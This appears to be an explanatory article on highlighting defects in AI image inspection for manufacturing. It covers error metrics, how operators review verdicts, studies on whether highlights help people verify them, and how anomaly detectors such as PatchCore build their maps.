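# Highlighting Defects in AI Image Inspection So That Operators Can Check the Verdict

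## How AI inspection works and what the operator decides

In visual inspection, a person or machine examines a manufactured product for visible faults, such as cracks, scratches or misprints. For most of the twentieth century, people did this by eye. Many factories now use image models, software that analyses a photograph of a product and returns a verdict of pass or fail. Some of these systems also return a highlight, a mark on the image (a coloured overlay, an outline or a box) showing where the model finds evidence of a defect. The highlight is for the operator, who in many plants can overturn the verdict.

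### From camera to verdict

*Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical sequence, designed for inspecting the printing on the chassis of Philips electric shavers. A camera photographs the chassis, and one model removes the background so that it can't affect the result. After a check of the print, a model named EfficientAD produces a score for how unusual the chassis looks and a heatmap, a coloured overlay that shows how suspicious each part of the image is. Software passes any chassis that scores below a threshold and sends the rest to another model, which names the type of fault (a fingerprint, a smudge, an interrupted print) and estimates how uncertain that answer is. Uncertain cases go to a person. The type of fault matters to the plant because a misaligned printing jig and a dusty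 stencil need different repairs.

The whole chain takes between half a second and one second per image. In a test on 24 real images, the best version of the fault-naming model got 20 right. The chain is still in development, and the team has not yet run all of it on products coming off the line.

People at the factory choose the threshold, and almost any choice leads to some errors. A lower threshold makes the model fail more good products (false alarms), while a higher one makes it pass more defective products (misses). A false alarm may waste a good product or interrupt production. NPR's *'It can outthink me'* (2026) describes a GE Appliances plant in Georgia where a camera shuts down part of the line when it spots an anomaly, such as the wrong gasket on an oven. Halting one assembly line costs the company $300 to $500 a minute. A miss costs nothing at the time, but the defective product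 moves on to the next process or to the customer.

### Learning from defects or from good products

Two kinds of model can produce the score. A classifier learns from images that people have labelled as good or defective. The labels often include the type of defect, which lets the classifier tell a scratch from a smudge. An anomaly detector learns only from images of good products and scores each new image by how much it differs from them. Its heatmap, called an anomaly map, shows how much each part of the image differs.

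Factories with few defect images often choose the anomaly detector, because a line that works well makes very few defective products to photograph. The shaver team had 50 good images for its anomaly detector. It also had 50 images covering three types of fault, only ten of them showing fingerprints, and used an image generator to make 500 artificial examples of each type before training its classifier. *Industrial Surface Defect Detection via Diffusion Generation and Asymmetric Student-Teacher Network* (2026) notes in its review of the field that classifiers need many labelled defects and also fail to detect types that were absent from their training. It describes training on normal samples as the mainstream of recent research. An anomaly detector needs no list of possible defects, so it can flag a new kind of crack as a departure from normal.

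An anomaly detector trained only on images of good products can also mistake a harmless change in lighting for a defect, so this approach can perform poorly. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, uses a microscope camera to inspect silicon sensors for one of its particle detectors. Grönroos, Pierini and Chernyavskaya (2023), in *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface*, trained an anomaly detector on 16,000 normal images and tested it on small patches of the sensor surface. Used alone, it missed 27% of the anomalous patches and raised false alarms on 37% of the normal ones. The team kept it as a preparatory step to make anomalies stand out, and added a classifier trained on 1,465 labelled anomalous patches. Training on good products alone is harder to justify where a factory can collect that many labelled examples.

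### Counting the errors

Suppose 20 of 1,000 products are defective. The model marks 65 products as defective, of which 16 are defective and 49 are good. It has therefore missed 4 defective products and raised 49 false alarms.

The defect detection rate is the share of defective products that the model identifies as defective, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The model also approves 931 of the 980 good products, or 95%. Balanced accuracy is the average of these two shares:

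balanced accuracy = ½ × (16/20 + 931/980) = ½ × (0.80 + 0.95) = 87.5%

The model's plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 947 of 1,000, or 94.7%. A rule that passes every product would have a higher accuracy, 98%, because it would be right about all 980 good products. But its defect detection rate would be zero, and its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

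*Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) describes work at Siemens with records of solder joints that an automatic optical inspection machine had failed. About 99% of them were false alarms. A dummy model that labelled every joint as good was 99.2% accurate and beat four of the five trained models in the comparison.

Balanced accuracy does not show what share of the failed products are actually good. In the invented batch, balanced accuracy is 87.5%, but 49 of the 65 failed products are good, so an operator who checks the failures will overturn about three out of four verdicts.

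### Which images a person reviews

Factories divide the work between model and operator in several ways, and the division determines which of the model's errors the operator has a chance to correct. The table applies each arrangement to the same batch. Where the operator reviews uncertain cases, the table assumes that the model marks 40 products as uncertain, including 3 of its misses and 25 of its false alarms.

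| The person reviews | Images to review | False alarms in view | Misses in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image | 1,000 | 49 of 49 | 4 of 4 |
| Failed products only | 65 | 49 of 49 | 0 of 4 |
| Failed products and a random 10% of passed ones | about 159 | 49 of 49 | 0.4 of 4 on average |
| Uncertain cases only | 40 | 25 of 49 | 3 of 4 |

An operator who reviews every image is shown every error but may not notice them all, and attention tends to slip when defects are rare. Reviewing every image also saves the least labour.

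In electronics, operators commonly review only the items that the machine fails. Circuit boards that pass the optical inspection described by Pfab and Rothering move straight to the next process, and boards that fail go to a manual station. *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* (2023) describes a plant where an operator judges each connecting pin that the machine has failed, and a second person examines it under a microscope at the repair stage. This gives people two chances to correct a false alarm but none to catch a defect that the machine has missed.

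Because so many failures are false alarms, some manufacturers would like to place another model before the manual station to clear the obvious ones. This shortens the queue, but operators never see the defective joints that the model clears by mistake. Pfab and Rothering allowed the added model to clear at most 1% of truly defective joints. Two models met their targets on test data, averaged over ten runs. On data recorded later, they cleared between 5% and 15% of the defective joints because the products and faults had changed over time.

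CERN's inspectors see the images that the model has flagged, plus a 10% sample of those it has passed. Grönroos and colleagues give a statistical reason for the sample and a psychological one, which is that people who saw only flagged images would drift into approving every flag. In a test on 5,030 images, the system flagged 97.5% of the anomalous ones and cut the number needing human review by 85%, with a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. It missed twelve anomalous images, two of which showed new kinds of anomaly. The team knows about all twelve because people labelled every image by hand for the test, which no factory would do every day. A 10% sample would show inspectors about one of them. Sampling therefore helps estimate how often the model misses anomalies, but catches few of the missed ones.

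The remaining arrangement sends a person only the images about which the model is least certain. *Active Learning for Automated Visual Inspection of Manufactured Products* (2021) uses the phrase "inspection by exception" for a version in which the person's answers also serve as new training labels. Sending only uncertain images uses an operator's time well if the model's errors lie close to the threshold, as most do in the table, but it misses errors the model makes with high confidence. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues warn that a model with few training samples may confidently give a familiar label to an unfamiliar defect. Their results also show that uncertainty is hard to measure. In a test with two types of fault, one method gave a value of zero for the kind of uncertainty that should reveal gaps in training, which they attribute to the method and the small test set.

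### Sandia's ceramic components

Sandia National Laboratories, a United States government laboratory, makes ceramic components for nuclear weapons. Its inspectors have spent up to an hour per part at a microscope looking for hairline cracks, chips and voids. *Sandia turns to lightweight AI to speed up ceramic inspections* (Buntz, May 2026) reports on the system meant to replace this microscope work.

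Optical cameras record the surface of a part, and acoustic imaging records its interior. The model divides each image into small patches and flags those that differ from the patterns it has learned, processing one image every 50 to 200 milliseconds. A web application then shows operators the raw image beside a copy with the anomaly overlay, and they can zoom in and take measurements. Operators have the final say on each finding and can confirm it, override it, or label it, for instance as a crack. The labels become training data for later models. If neither the model nor the operator can identify a flagged spot, the part leaves the line for manual examination or an engineering review.

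The project aims to detect more than 99% of defects and to inspect each part in minutes. These were still targets in May, when the system was being installed, and Sandia National Laboratories' *AI's eyes to help with component inspections* gave early autumn as the scheduled start. Testing the detection target will take some effort because some defects appear in one in a thousand parts or fewer. To get some of its validation data, the team damages parts on purpose, sometimes with a hammer.

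Jesse Adamczyk, the engineer who leads the project, expects operators to check that the highlights mark real defects and to catch any defect the model misses. The software makes the second task harder by sorting findings by anomaly score, so that an inspector can look at the top-ranked one and decide on the part at once. This is sound for rejecting a part, since one real crack is enough, but not for passing one. If the model has given a crack a low score, an inspector who passes the part after seeing one harmless finding at the top will never reach the crack. Sandia's operators can review everything, but the ranking may lead them to review only what the model flagged.

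### How well people inspect without help

Adamczyk puts the effectiveness of manual inspection in industry in the "ballpark of 80%", and research supports his estimate. See, Drury and colleagues report in *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* that most inspection tasks have error rates of 20% to 30%, a range they take from a 1975 study. They add that misses are much more common than false alarms.

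For *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, Judi See, a human-factors researcher at Sandia, had 82 inspectors from the American nuclear weapons complex examine 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly above the industry average of 80%. They also rejected 35% of the good ones, which See acknowledges is the reverse of the usual pattern. Their balanced accuracy was 75%. At those rates, inspectors of the invented batch would find 17 of the 20 defects and reject 343 good products.

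Accuracy for a particular type of defect can be far from the average. Preliminary figures from the same project, in See (2014), *Visual Inspection Reliability Study*, ranged from about 10% for some types to 90% for others. Her review of research since the 1950s found no defect that every inspector detects, and found that detection is not stable over time. The experiment also included a second inspection, guided by how confident inspectors were in their first decisions, but this did not effectively improve overall accuracy.

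Human inspectors make mistakes partly because of their own limits and partly because of the job. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (Rožanec, Montini and colleagues, 2023) lists fatigue, distraction and bias among human weaknesses, and endurance and consistent decisions among the strengths of machines. See, Drury and colleagues add poor lighting, noise, unclear standards and social pressure to the causes, and recommend at most two hours of continuous inspection. Too little time to inspect leads to misses, and too much leads to false alarms.

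They also separate inspection into searching for a possible defect and deciding whether it is bad enough to reject the product. People are less likely to do well at searching than at deciding, and a model that highlights possible defects can take over the search. The operator still makes the decision, and their errors of judgement then matter more.

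## What a highlight lets an operator check that a pass/fail verdict does not

When a model reports only "fail", the operator has to search the whole image for the defect, but a highlight gives them one place to look first.

### Verdict, score and highlight

In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) had people inspect photographs of chocolate moulds with the help of a simulated model. Each mould held 81 bars and measured 1,180 by 615 pixels on screen, and a defect was about 20 pixels across. In one part of the experiment, people saw only a message that the chocolate was faulty or okay. The team calls this an indirect cue because it indicates whether there is a defect but not where. In another part, every fail also came with a direct cue, a red box around the suspected spot that covered less than 1% of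 the mould.

When an indirect cue signals a fail, the operator has to search through 81 bars for the defect. If they find one, they can reject the mould, but if they find nothing, they can't tell whether the model raised a false alarm or they missed the defect. Earlier studies that Müller and colleagues review suggest that people don't make good use of such cues. Even reliable cues sometimes failed to improve detection, because people kept searching for themselves and often contradicted correct verdicts.

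A score also indicates how likely a defect is, according to the model. In an experiment described in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), Siemens factory workers saw a quality score between 0 (almost certainly defective) and 100 (almost certainly faultless). A score of 3 may justify a longer search than a score of 45, so scores can help operators divide their time between products. But operators cannot check a score directly against the product, and they have as large an area to search as they would with only a pass/fail verdict.

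Some of the Siemens workers also saw a heatmap, which gave them a location to compare with their own knowledge of the product. The heatmap left the score unchanged and, as Senoner and colleagues point out, did not improve the model's predictive performance.

### Five cases, three displays

A model can rightly fail a product but highlight the wrong place. Müller and colleagues therefore distinguish five cases by whether the verdict is right and, for rightly failed products, whether the highlight is in the right place. The confusingly named "correct rejection" means correctly rejecting the hypothesis that there is a defect, so the product passes. The table assumes that the system marks only the products it fails, as theirs did.

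| Case | What the operator sees | What checking the highlight can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detection: the model fails a defective product and marks the defect | "Fail", with a mark on the defect | The product is defective |
| Correct rejection: the model passes a good product | "Pass", with no mark | Nothing; only a search of the whole image can support the pass |
| Miss: the model passes a defective product | "Pass", with no mark | Nothing; only a search of the whole image can reveal the defect |
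| False alarm: the model fails a good product | "Fail", with a mark on an intact area | The marked area is intact; the rest still needs a search |
| Misplaced highlight: the model fails a defective product but marks the wrong place | "Fail", with a mark on an intact area | The marked area is intact; only a search of the rest can reveal the defect |

The operator sees one of three displays: no highlight, a highlight on a visible defect, or a highlight where no defect is visible. If there is no highlight, a missed defect looks the same as a correct pass until someone finds the defect. If the highlight is where no defect is visible, it could be a false alarm or a misplaced mark on an image that does contain a defect. The operator can decide from the highlight alone only when it marks a visible defect.

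An operator needs to find only one defect to reject a product, but to approve it they need to know that no part is defective. A highlight covers only one part, so checking it is not enough to approve the product.

The invented batch of 1,000 products shows how much evidence a highlight on an intact area provides. The model failed 65 products, of which 16 were defective. Suppose that it misplaced the highlight on 4 of those 16, and that operators always recognise a defect when the highlight is on it.

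| Display | Products | Defective | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail, defect visible at the mark | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Fail, marked area intact | 53 | 4 | 7.5% |
| Pass, no mark | 935 | 4 | 0.4% |

If an operator finds the marked area intact on a product the model failed, the chance that the product is defective drops from about 25% to 7.5%, which is still nearly four times the 2% rate of the whole batch. An operator who approves all 53 such products lets through as many defects as the model missed among the 935 products it passed.

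In the chocolate experiments, misplaced highlights were as common as false alarms, so when the highlighted area was intact, the mould had a defect elsewhere half the time. Participants did not know these rates and often concluded that the mould was good. They missed more of these defects than with the verdict alone.

To confirm a fail, the operator must be able to recognise a defect. This was easy with the chocolate, where every deviation counted as a fault. On a material with harmless stains or grain, the operator also has to judge whether a mark is bad enough to matter, and Müller and colleagues suggest that a highlight might make operators more likely to reject ambiguous cases.

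Software could also use an anomaly map to highlight the most suspicious spot on a product that passed because it scored below the threshold. Operators could then check that spot first for a missed defect. This would help them find defects that the model scored slightly too low, but not those that it scored like normal material.

### Where the defect is and what the model used

People often expect a highlight to show both where the defect is and what the model used to reach its verdict. Localisation accuracy measures how well the highlight coincides with the defect, while faithfulness measures how well it reflects what the model used.

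Suppose a model inspects polished metal plates. In its training images, the scratched plates also had a patch of glare, because the photographer tilted them to make the scratch visible. The model has learned to fail plates with glare. It now fails a plate that has a scratch with a bright reflection beside it.

A faithful highlight would mark the reflection. The operator would see a harmless bright patch and might approve a scratched plate, but an engineer who saw the same thing on fifty plates would learn that the model needs retraining. If the plant instead used a separate program to outline scratches, the highlight would fall on the scratch and the operator would rightly reject the plate, but nobody would discover that the model is likely to pass a scratched plate without glare.

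Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, tested a simple anomaly detector on photographs of real products. The detector scores an image by its pixel-by-pixel distance from similar images of good products, and it did well on five kinds of item, including bottles, pills and toothbrushes. The team computed how much each pixel contributed to the score. Most of the contribution came from the actual defect, but a smaller part came from irrelevant background, mainly from very fine detail in the image.

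The team then shrank the photographs with a different method, which smooths out fine detail. The images were, if anything, better, but the share of defects that the model missed rose from 4% to 26%. An operator who saw the heatmaps before the change would have found most of them convincing, because they located the defects well. The only sign of the weakness was a faint contribution from the background, which the team traced to fine detail through further analysis.

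A misplaced highlight can have two causes. The model may have used something other than the defect, or it may have used the defect but the highlighting method marked the wrong place. Müller and colleagues note that different methods can produce very different highlights for the same classifier. The operator can't tell from one image which cause is responsible, but engineers can test localisation and faithfulness separately before anyone relies on the highlight.

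Localisation matters more than faithfulness for the decision about one product. The operator needs to know whether this plate has a scratch, and a mark on the scratch is enough to confirm that, however the model reached its verdict. Faithfulness matters more to the people who maintain the model, who need to know how it will behave on future plates.

### The argument from verifiability

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the model's answer. Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than faithfulness for a single decision.

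Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. A model predicts that a route exists from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must either solve the maze or trust the answer. If the model also draws the route, the person can trace it to check whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check.

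A highlight on a scratch works like a route drawn through a maze, and it has the same weakness. If the drawn route crosses a wall, the maze may still have another route that works. Fok and Weld call this one-sided verifiability. Similarly, if the highlighted area is undamaged, the highlight is wrong, but the part may still have a defect elsewhere, so the fail verdict may still be right.

They also consider a maze with three exits, in which the model names the exit with the shortest route. They expect that drawing one route would help little, because the person would need to compare it with the best routes to the other exits. Approving a product poses a similar problem, because approval depends on every part of the image.

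To support the argument, Fok and Weld reviewed published experiments covering 29 decision tasks, from predicting reoffending to answering quiz questions. They asked whether people working with a model and its explanations did better than both the people alone and the model alone. People with explanations did better than both in all five tasks where the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, the model's answer and confidence score had been enough to produce the improvement without any explanation. Two of the tasks without this improvement used attribution maps on general images, so a heatmap does not always allow verification.

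The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations allowed verification, using results that were already published. The test is also demanding. A highlight that helps operators find more defects is useful to a factory even if the model alone would have done slightly better.

More recent research on language models has found similar effects. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large controlled experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Source citations and visible inconsistencies in wrong explanations were associated with less overreliance. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), retrieved passages and generated explanations both helped people check answers more efficiently than the full document did, but the explanations increased reliance on the model while the passages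 reduced it. An operator could likewise treat a heatmap as evidence to inspect or as a sign that the model is competent.

### The cost of checking

An operator who could verify a verdict may still not bother. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats overreliance as the outcome of a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right, and accept the model's answer when checking seems like too much work. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking much easier.

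Five experiments with 731 people used mazes with four exits, only one of which was correct. A simulated model picked an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route drawn on the maze. In small and medium mazes, the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong answer. In the largest mazes, with 50 squares on each side, people who saw the route accepted wrong answers less often. These mazes take a lot of work to solve, so the route saved people much more effort.

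The form of the explanation mattered too. Written directions ("left, up, right") described the same route, but people given them accepted wrong answers about as often as people with no explanation. When the display coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people tried this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus for each correct maze was 50 cents instead of one cent.

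The maze experiments leave out the case that causes most trouble in inspection, a correct answer with a bad explanation, such as a correct verdict with a misplaced highlight. The simulated model's route went through a wall whenever its answer was wrong and was correct whenever its answer was right, so participants were always right to reject an answer after seeing a bad route.

The same weighing of costs can explain why operators stop at an intact highlight. In the invented batch, 4 of the 53 products with an intact highlight are defective. If a full search always finds the defect, searching these products is worthwhile only when letting a defect through costs more than about 13 times as much as a search. For passed products the figure is about 234, and a system that marks only failed products does not lower it. Operators will therefore often have good reason not to search passed products,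 and the highlights will not help them find the defects the system missed.

Müller and colleagues interpret their own results similarly. In the chocolate experiments, people treated a highlight on intact chocolate as evidence against the verdict. By contrast, if a model classified a photograph as a dog and highlighted the grass, few people would conclude that the animal is not a dog; they would suspect the model or the highlight. One explanation for the difference is that anyone can see a dog at a glance, whereas checking 81 bars takes time. People may have judged the verdict by the evidence in front of them because other evidence took longer to collect.

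### A scratch, a missing part and a hidden defect

When a highlight marks a visible scratch, the operator can look at the mark, see the scratch and reject the product. How much the highlight helps depends on how hard the defect is to find, which can vary widely even within one product. In Müller and colleagues' first experiment, people made errors on 4% of moulds with air bubbles and 45% of those with fractures. A box around an air bubble adds little because most people would have found the bubble anyway, but a highlight could help more with fractures.

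A missing component is harder to verify because the highlight may fall on a spot that looks clean. *SALAD* (Fučka, Zavrtanik and Skočaj, 2025) distinguishes structural anomalies, such as scratches and dents, from logical ones, such as a missing part or the wrong number of parts. Every visible piece of a product with a logical anomaly can look normal. An operator who expects to find damage at the mark may see smooth circuit board where a capacitor should be, mistake the verdict for a false alarm and approve the board.

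To verify this kind of fail, the operator has to know what belongs at the marked place. Many experienced workers do, and others can check a picture of a good product. At Siemens, where the defects included missing and wrong components, Senoner and colleagues gave every worker such a reference image and gave some of them a heatmap as well. With the heatmap, a worker has to compare only the marked place in the two pictures instead of comparing them part by part.

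Some logical anomalies have no single correct location. Fučka and colleagues describe a bag that should hold one long screw and one short one but holds two long ones. Either long screw could be the wrong one, so highlighting one is as reasonable as highlighting both. *Contextual Affinity Distillation for Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) also notes that missing objects are difficult to annotate pixel by pixel. A mark on one long screw is useful to the operator only as a prompt to count the screws, because examining the marked screw alone will reveal nothing wrong with it.

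A highlight helps least with a defect that the operator's image does not show. If the model works from the same photograph and the photograph contains no trace of the defect, the model will probably pass the product, and the operator will see an image with no highlight.

A different problem arises when the model uses a measurement that the operator doesn't see. *The MVTec 3D-AD Dataset for Unsupervised 3D Anomaly Detection and Localization* (2021) provides three-dimensional scans of products together with colour images. Its annotations mark defects in the scans and include pixels from the colour image only where the defect is also visible there. A shallow dent might appear clearly in the depth measurements and hardly at all in the photograph. If the software draws the model's highlight on the photograph, then even when the highlight is in the right place, the operator will see what looks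 like an intact surface and have the same reason to overturn the verdict as with a false alarm.

Fok and Weld similarly acknowledge that an explanation can do little to help a person verify an answer when the facts that decide it are not evident to that person. In a factory, unlike in predicting reoffending, someone can often get those facts. The software can display the depth scan beside the photograph, or the operator can run a finger over the marked spot on the part.

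## Producing a highlight with a model trained on good products

An anomaly detector builds its anomaly map by comparing a new image with good products, one small area at a time. Some methods compare pixels. Most newer methods compare features, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces to describe what an area looks like.

### Comparing an image with a reference

The most obvious way to find a difference is to subtract a photograph of a good product from the new one, pixel by pixel. Bergmann, Löwe and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Unsupervised Defect Segmentation by Applying Structural Similarity to Autoencoders*, describe two weaknesses of this approach. An edge that has moved slightly produces a large difference, while a defect that changes the pattern but not the brightness produces a small one. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM) instead, which compares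 small patches by their brightness, contrast and pattern. For two patches p and q:

SSIM(p, q) = [(2μₚμ_q + c₁) × (2σₚq + c₂)] / [(μₚ² + μ_q² + c₁) × (σₚ² + σ_q² + c₂)]

Here μₚ and μ_q are the average brightness of each patch, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The variances σₚ² and σ_q² measure how much the pixels in each patch differ from that patch's average. The covariance σₚq is positive if the two patches are light and dark in the same places, and zero if their patterns are unrelated. The constants c₁ and c₂, usually 0.01 and 0.03, keep the result stable when the other terms are close to zero. Identical patches have an SSIM of 1, and all others have a lower value.

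Suppose a patch of the reference image has four pixels, two light (0.6) above two dark (0.2). The table compares this patch with the same place in three new photographs.

| New photograph | Top row | Bottom row | Average | Variance | Covariance | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component fitted sideways | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Good product, brighter light | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
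| Good product, one pixel too high | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |

The reference patch has an average of 0.4 and a variance of 0.04, so the calculation for the sideways component is:

SSIM = [(2 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.01) × (2 × 0 + 0.03)] / [(0.16 + 0.16 + 0.01) × (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.03)] = 0.27

In all three photographs, the pixels differ from the reference by 0.2 on average, so subtraction would score them the same. The brighter light has little effect on the SSIM score, but the good product that has moved by one pixel scores almost as badly as the sideways component. The tiny patch exaggerates this problem, because real patches are often 11 pixels wide. SSIM is less sensitive to displaced edges than subtraction is, but the product still has to be in nearly the same position as in the reference.

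To make an anomaly map, software moves the patch across the image, calculates the SSIM at each position and subtracts it from 1, so high values mean large differences. Senoner and colleagues used SSIM for the quality score in their Siemens experiment.

### Comparing patches with a store of good ones

*Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced PatchCore, which depends less on the product's position because it compares each patch with patches from anywhere in a collection of good images. Many later detectors use the same idea. The engineer who leads Sandia's ceramic inspection project, quoted by Buntz, names PatchCore as one of the original patch-based methods.

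PatchCore uses a network already trained to classify everyday photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, and the factory does not retrain it. PatchCore takes features for each position in an image from the network's middle layers, because features from the last layers are less precise about location and better suited to ImageNet's categories than to scratched metal. It then averages the features over a neighbourhood of three by three positions so that they also reflect the immediate surroundings.

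PatchCore then stores the features of the good products in a memory bank. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) describes a version with 784 patches per image, so 200 to 300 good images produce about 200,000 entries. Many are almost identical, and searching them all is slow. PatchCore keeps a small selection, built by repeatedly adding the entry farthest from those already chosen. This keeps unusual but normal patches that a random selection might lose. In tests by Roth and colleagues, keeping 1% of the entries cut the time per image from 0.6 to 0.17 seconds and hardly affected accuracy.

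When a new image arrives, PatchCore measures the distance from each of its patches to the nearest entry in the memory bank. Suppose the product is a metal plate and the network describes each patch with only two numbers. The memory bank has two entries, one for plain metal (2, 1) and one for the edge of the plate (10, 1). A patch of the new image has the features (5, 5):

distance to plain metal = √((5 − 2)² + (5 − 1)²) = 5.0

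distance to edge = √((5 − 10)² + (5 − 1)²) = 6.4

The nearest entry is plain metal, so the patch gets the value 5.0. If the image has nine patches, the full set of distances might look like this:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Centre | 0.7 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| Bottom | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

One damaged patch is enough to make a product defective, so the image score is the largest distance, 5.0. This is above the threshold of 3.0, so the verdict is fail. If the software outlines everything above the threshold, the highlight is on the right-hand side of the centre row.

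The grid is much coarser than the photograph, so PatchCore enlarges it to the size of the image by blending neighbouring values, and then smooths the result. Halfway between the 2.6 in the middle and the 5.0 on the right, the enlarged map has a value of 3.8 before smoothing. The outline therefore extends into the middle patch, although that patch scored below the threshold. In an image 224 pixels wide with 28 patches per row, the grid has only one distance for every 8 pixels of width, so an operator should not rely much on the exact border of a highlight.

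### Reconstruction and teacher-student methods

A model can also draw what the product would look like without defects. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Because it was trained only on good products, it should rebuild normal areas well and defects badly. The difference between the original and the rebuilt image is the anomaly map.

Bergmann and colleagues trained an autoencoder on clean checkerboard patterns and then gave it a checkerboard with grey strokes and dots. The rebuilt image had no strokes or dots, as intended, but its edges were slightly inaccurate. Pixel-by-pixel subtraction highlighted these edges as well as the defects, while SSIM gave more weight to the defects. An autoencoder can also fail by rebuilding a defect so accurately that no difference remains.

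Teacher-student methods compare the outputs of two networks. The teacher has already learned general visual features, and the student learns to reproduce them on images of good products. The student has not been trained on scratches, so its output tends to differ from the teacher's where there is one. The map shows the size of the difference at each position.

EfficientAD, the anomaly detector in the shaver inspection system, combines both approaches. *PUAD* (Sugawara and Imamura, 2024) describes it as having a teacher, a student and an autoencoder. The difference between the teacher's and student's outputs gives a map of local faults such as scratches. Part of the student's output imitates the autoencoder's, and the difference between that part and the autoencoder's output gives a map of faults in the overall arrangement. EfficientAD merges the two maps and uses the highest value as the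 image score.

### The detectors of 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors keep these designs but use stronger networks and are designed with more attention to real factory conditions. Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026) report in *SuperADD* that the best entries in a 2025 industrial competition mostly built on INP-Former, a reconstruction method. INP-Former derives its examples of normal appearance from the image under inspection, so they share its lighting, unlike a reference photograph from another day. It then rebuilds only the normal content of the image.

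SuperADD, a successor to PatchCore, entered the 2026 competition, which required entrants to use the same configuration for all types of product. Many earlier entrants had tuned their methods to each type. SuperADD uses DINOv3, a general-purpose image network with about 840 million parameters (the numbers that a network learns in training). It compares patches at four layers of the network, each with its own memory bank, and averages the four distance maps. The team reports that it outlined defects slightly more accurately than the best entry of 2025.

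SuperADD also sets the threshold differently from SuperAD, the 2025 method it builds on. SuperAD chose its thresholds using test images with known defects, which a new production line may not have. SuperADD sets aside one in eight of the good images and measures how far their patches are from the memory bank. The threshold is the value that 95% of these distances stay below, multiplied by about 1.3 to 1.5. If that value were 2.0 for the metal plates, the threshold would be about 2.6 to 3.0.

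SuperADD also cleans up the shape of the highlight. A long scratch often appears on the map as a broken line because parts of it fall below the threshold. The software bridges the gaps where the map reaches at least 80% of the threshold, then fills any area the highlight encloses. The operator gets a continuous mark that is easier to recognise as a scratch. But if a scratch forms a ring, the software will also mark the intact material inside it.

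Some teams have focused on highlights that spread too far. *SwinAD* (2026) reconstructs network features instead of pixels, at several stages. The paper links overly active maps to more false positives and less accurate borders, and reports better localisation when the defect occupies a very small part of the image.

### How closely the highlight matches the verdict

When the image score is the highest value on the map, the highlight and the verdict depend on the same numbers, so the system needs no separate method to work out afterwards which part of the image affected the verdict. A fail means that at least one place on the map exceeds the threshold, and the highest value marks the largest measured difference. If the patch on the right of the metal plate had a distance of 1.0 instead of 5.0, the score would drop to 2.6 and the plate would pass.

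In many detectors, the score can differ slightly from the highest value in the map. The original PatchCore multiplies the largest distance by a factor that depends on the nearest entry in the memory bank. The factor is higher if that entry is unusual among good products. With a factor of 0.9, the plate's score would be 4.5, so the plate would pass at a threshold of 4.8 even though the map reaches 5.0. Smoothing the map after the software has calculated the score can also lower a narrow peak. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* leaves out the factor, so the same distances determine both the score and the map.

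Even a map that matches the verdict exactly shows only that an area differs from the good products. It does not identify the defect, because the model has never learned to tell a crack from a fingerprint, and it does not show the cause, such as a worn tool or a dirty stencil. A larger distance does not mean a more serious defect, since a bright fibre on a ceramic part may be farther from anything in the memory bank than a hairline crack that would ruin the part.

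The map also doesn't show which features made the patch unusual, so it may not reveal a weakness like the reliance on fine image detail that Kauffmann and colleagues found.

### Dust, lighting and other harmless differences

An anomaly detector will mark a harmless difference if nothing similar was in its good images. Dust is a common example. Senoner and colleagues name dust and changes in lighting as reasons why wrong predictions can always occur. A highlight on dust is accurate in a sense, because the dust is there and was not in the good images. The operator has to recognise it and decide that it doesn't matter.

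Lighting is harder to recognise as the cause because it can change how the product looks without leaving anything to find. Roming and colleagues prepared SuperADD for this by randomly varying the brightness of the training images by up to 20% in either direction. Overall accuracy fell only slightly on photographs that included unfamiliar lighting, but accuracy on reflective metal cans dropped from an already low level to almost nothing. Changing the brightness of a whole image does not imitate a reflection that moves across a curved surface.

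Moving the product causes fewer problems for PatchCore than for a fixed reference, because PatchCore can match a patch to a good patch from another position. But the detector can still react to an area that was never visible in training. With loose goods such as rice and walnuts, Roming and colleagues found false detections in empty areas of the image. They reduced these by processing the image in smaller windows. This produced false marks at the borders between windows until they made the windows overlap. Such highlights come from the processing and have no visible cause on the product.

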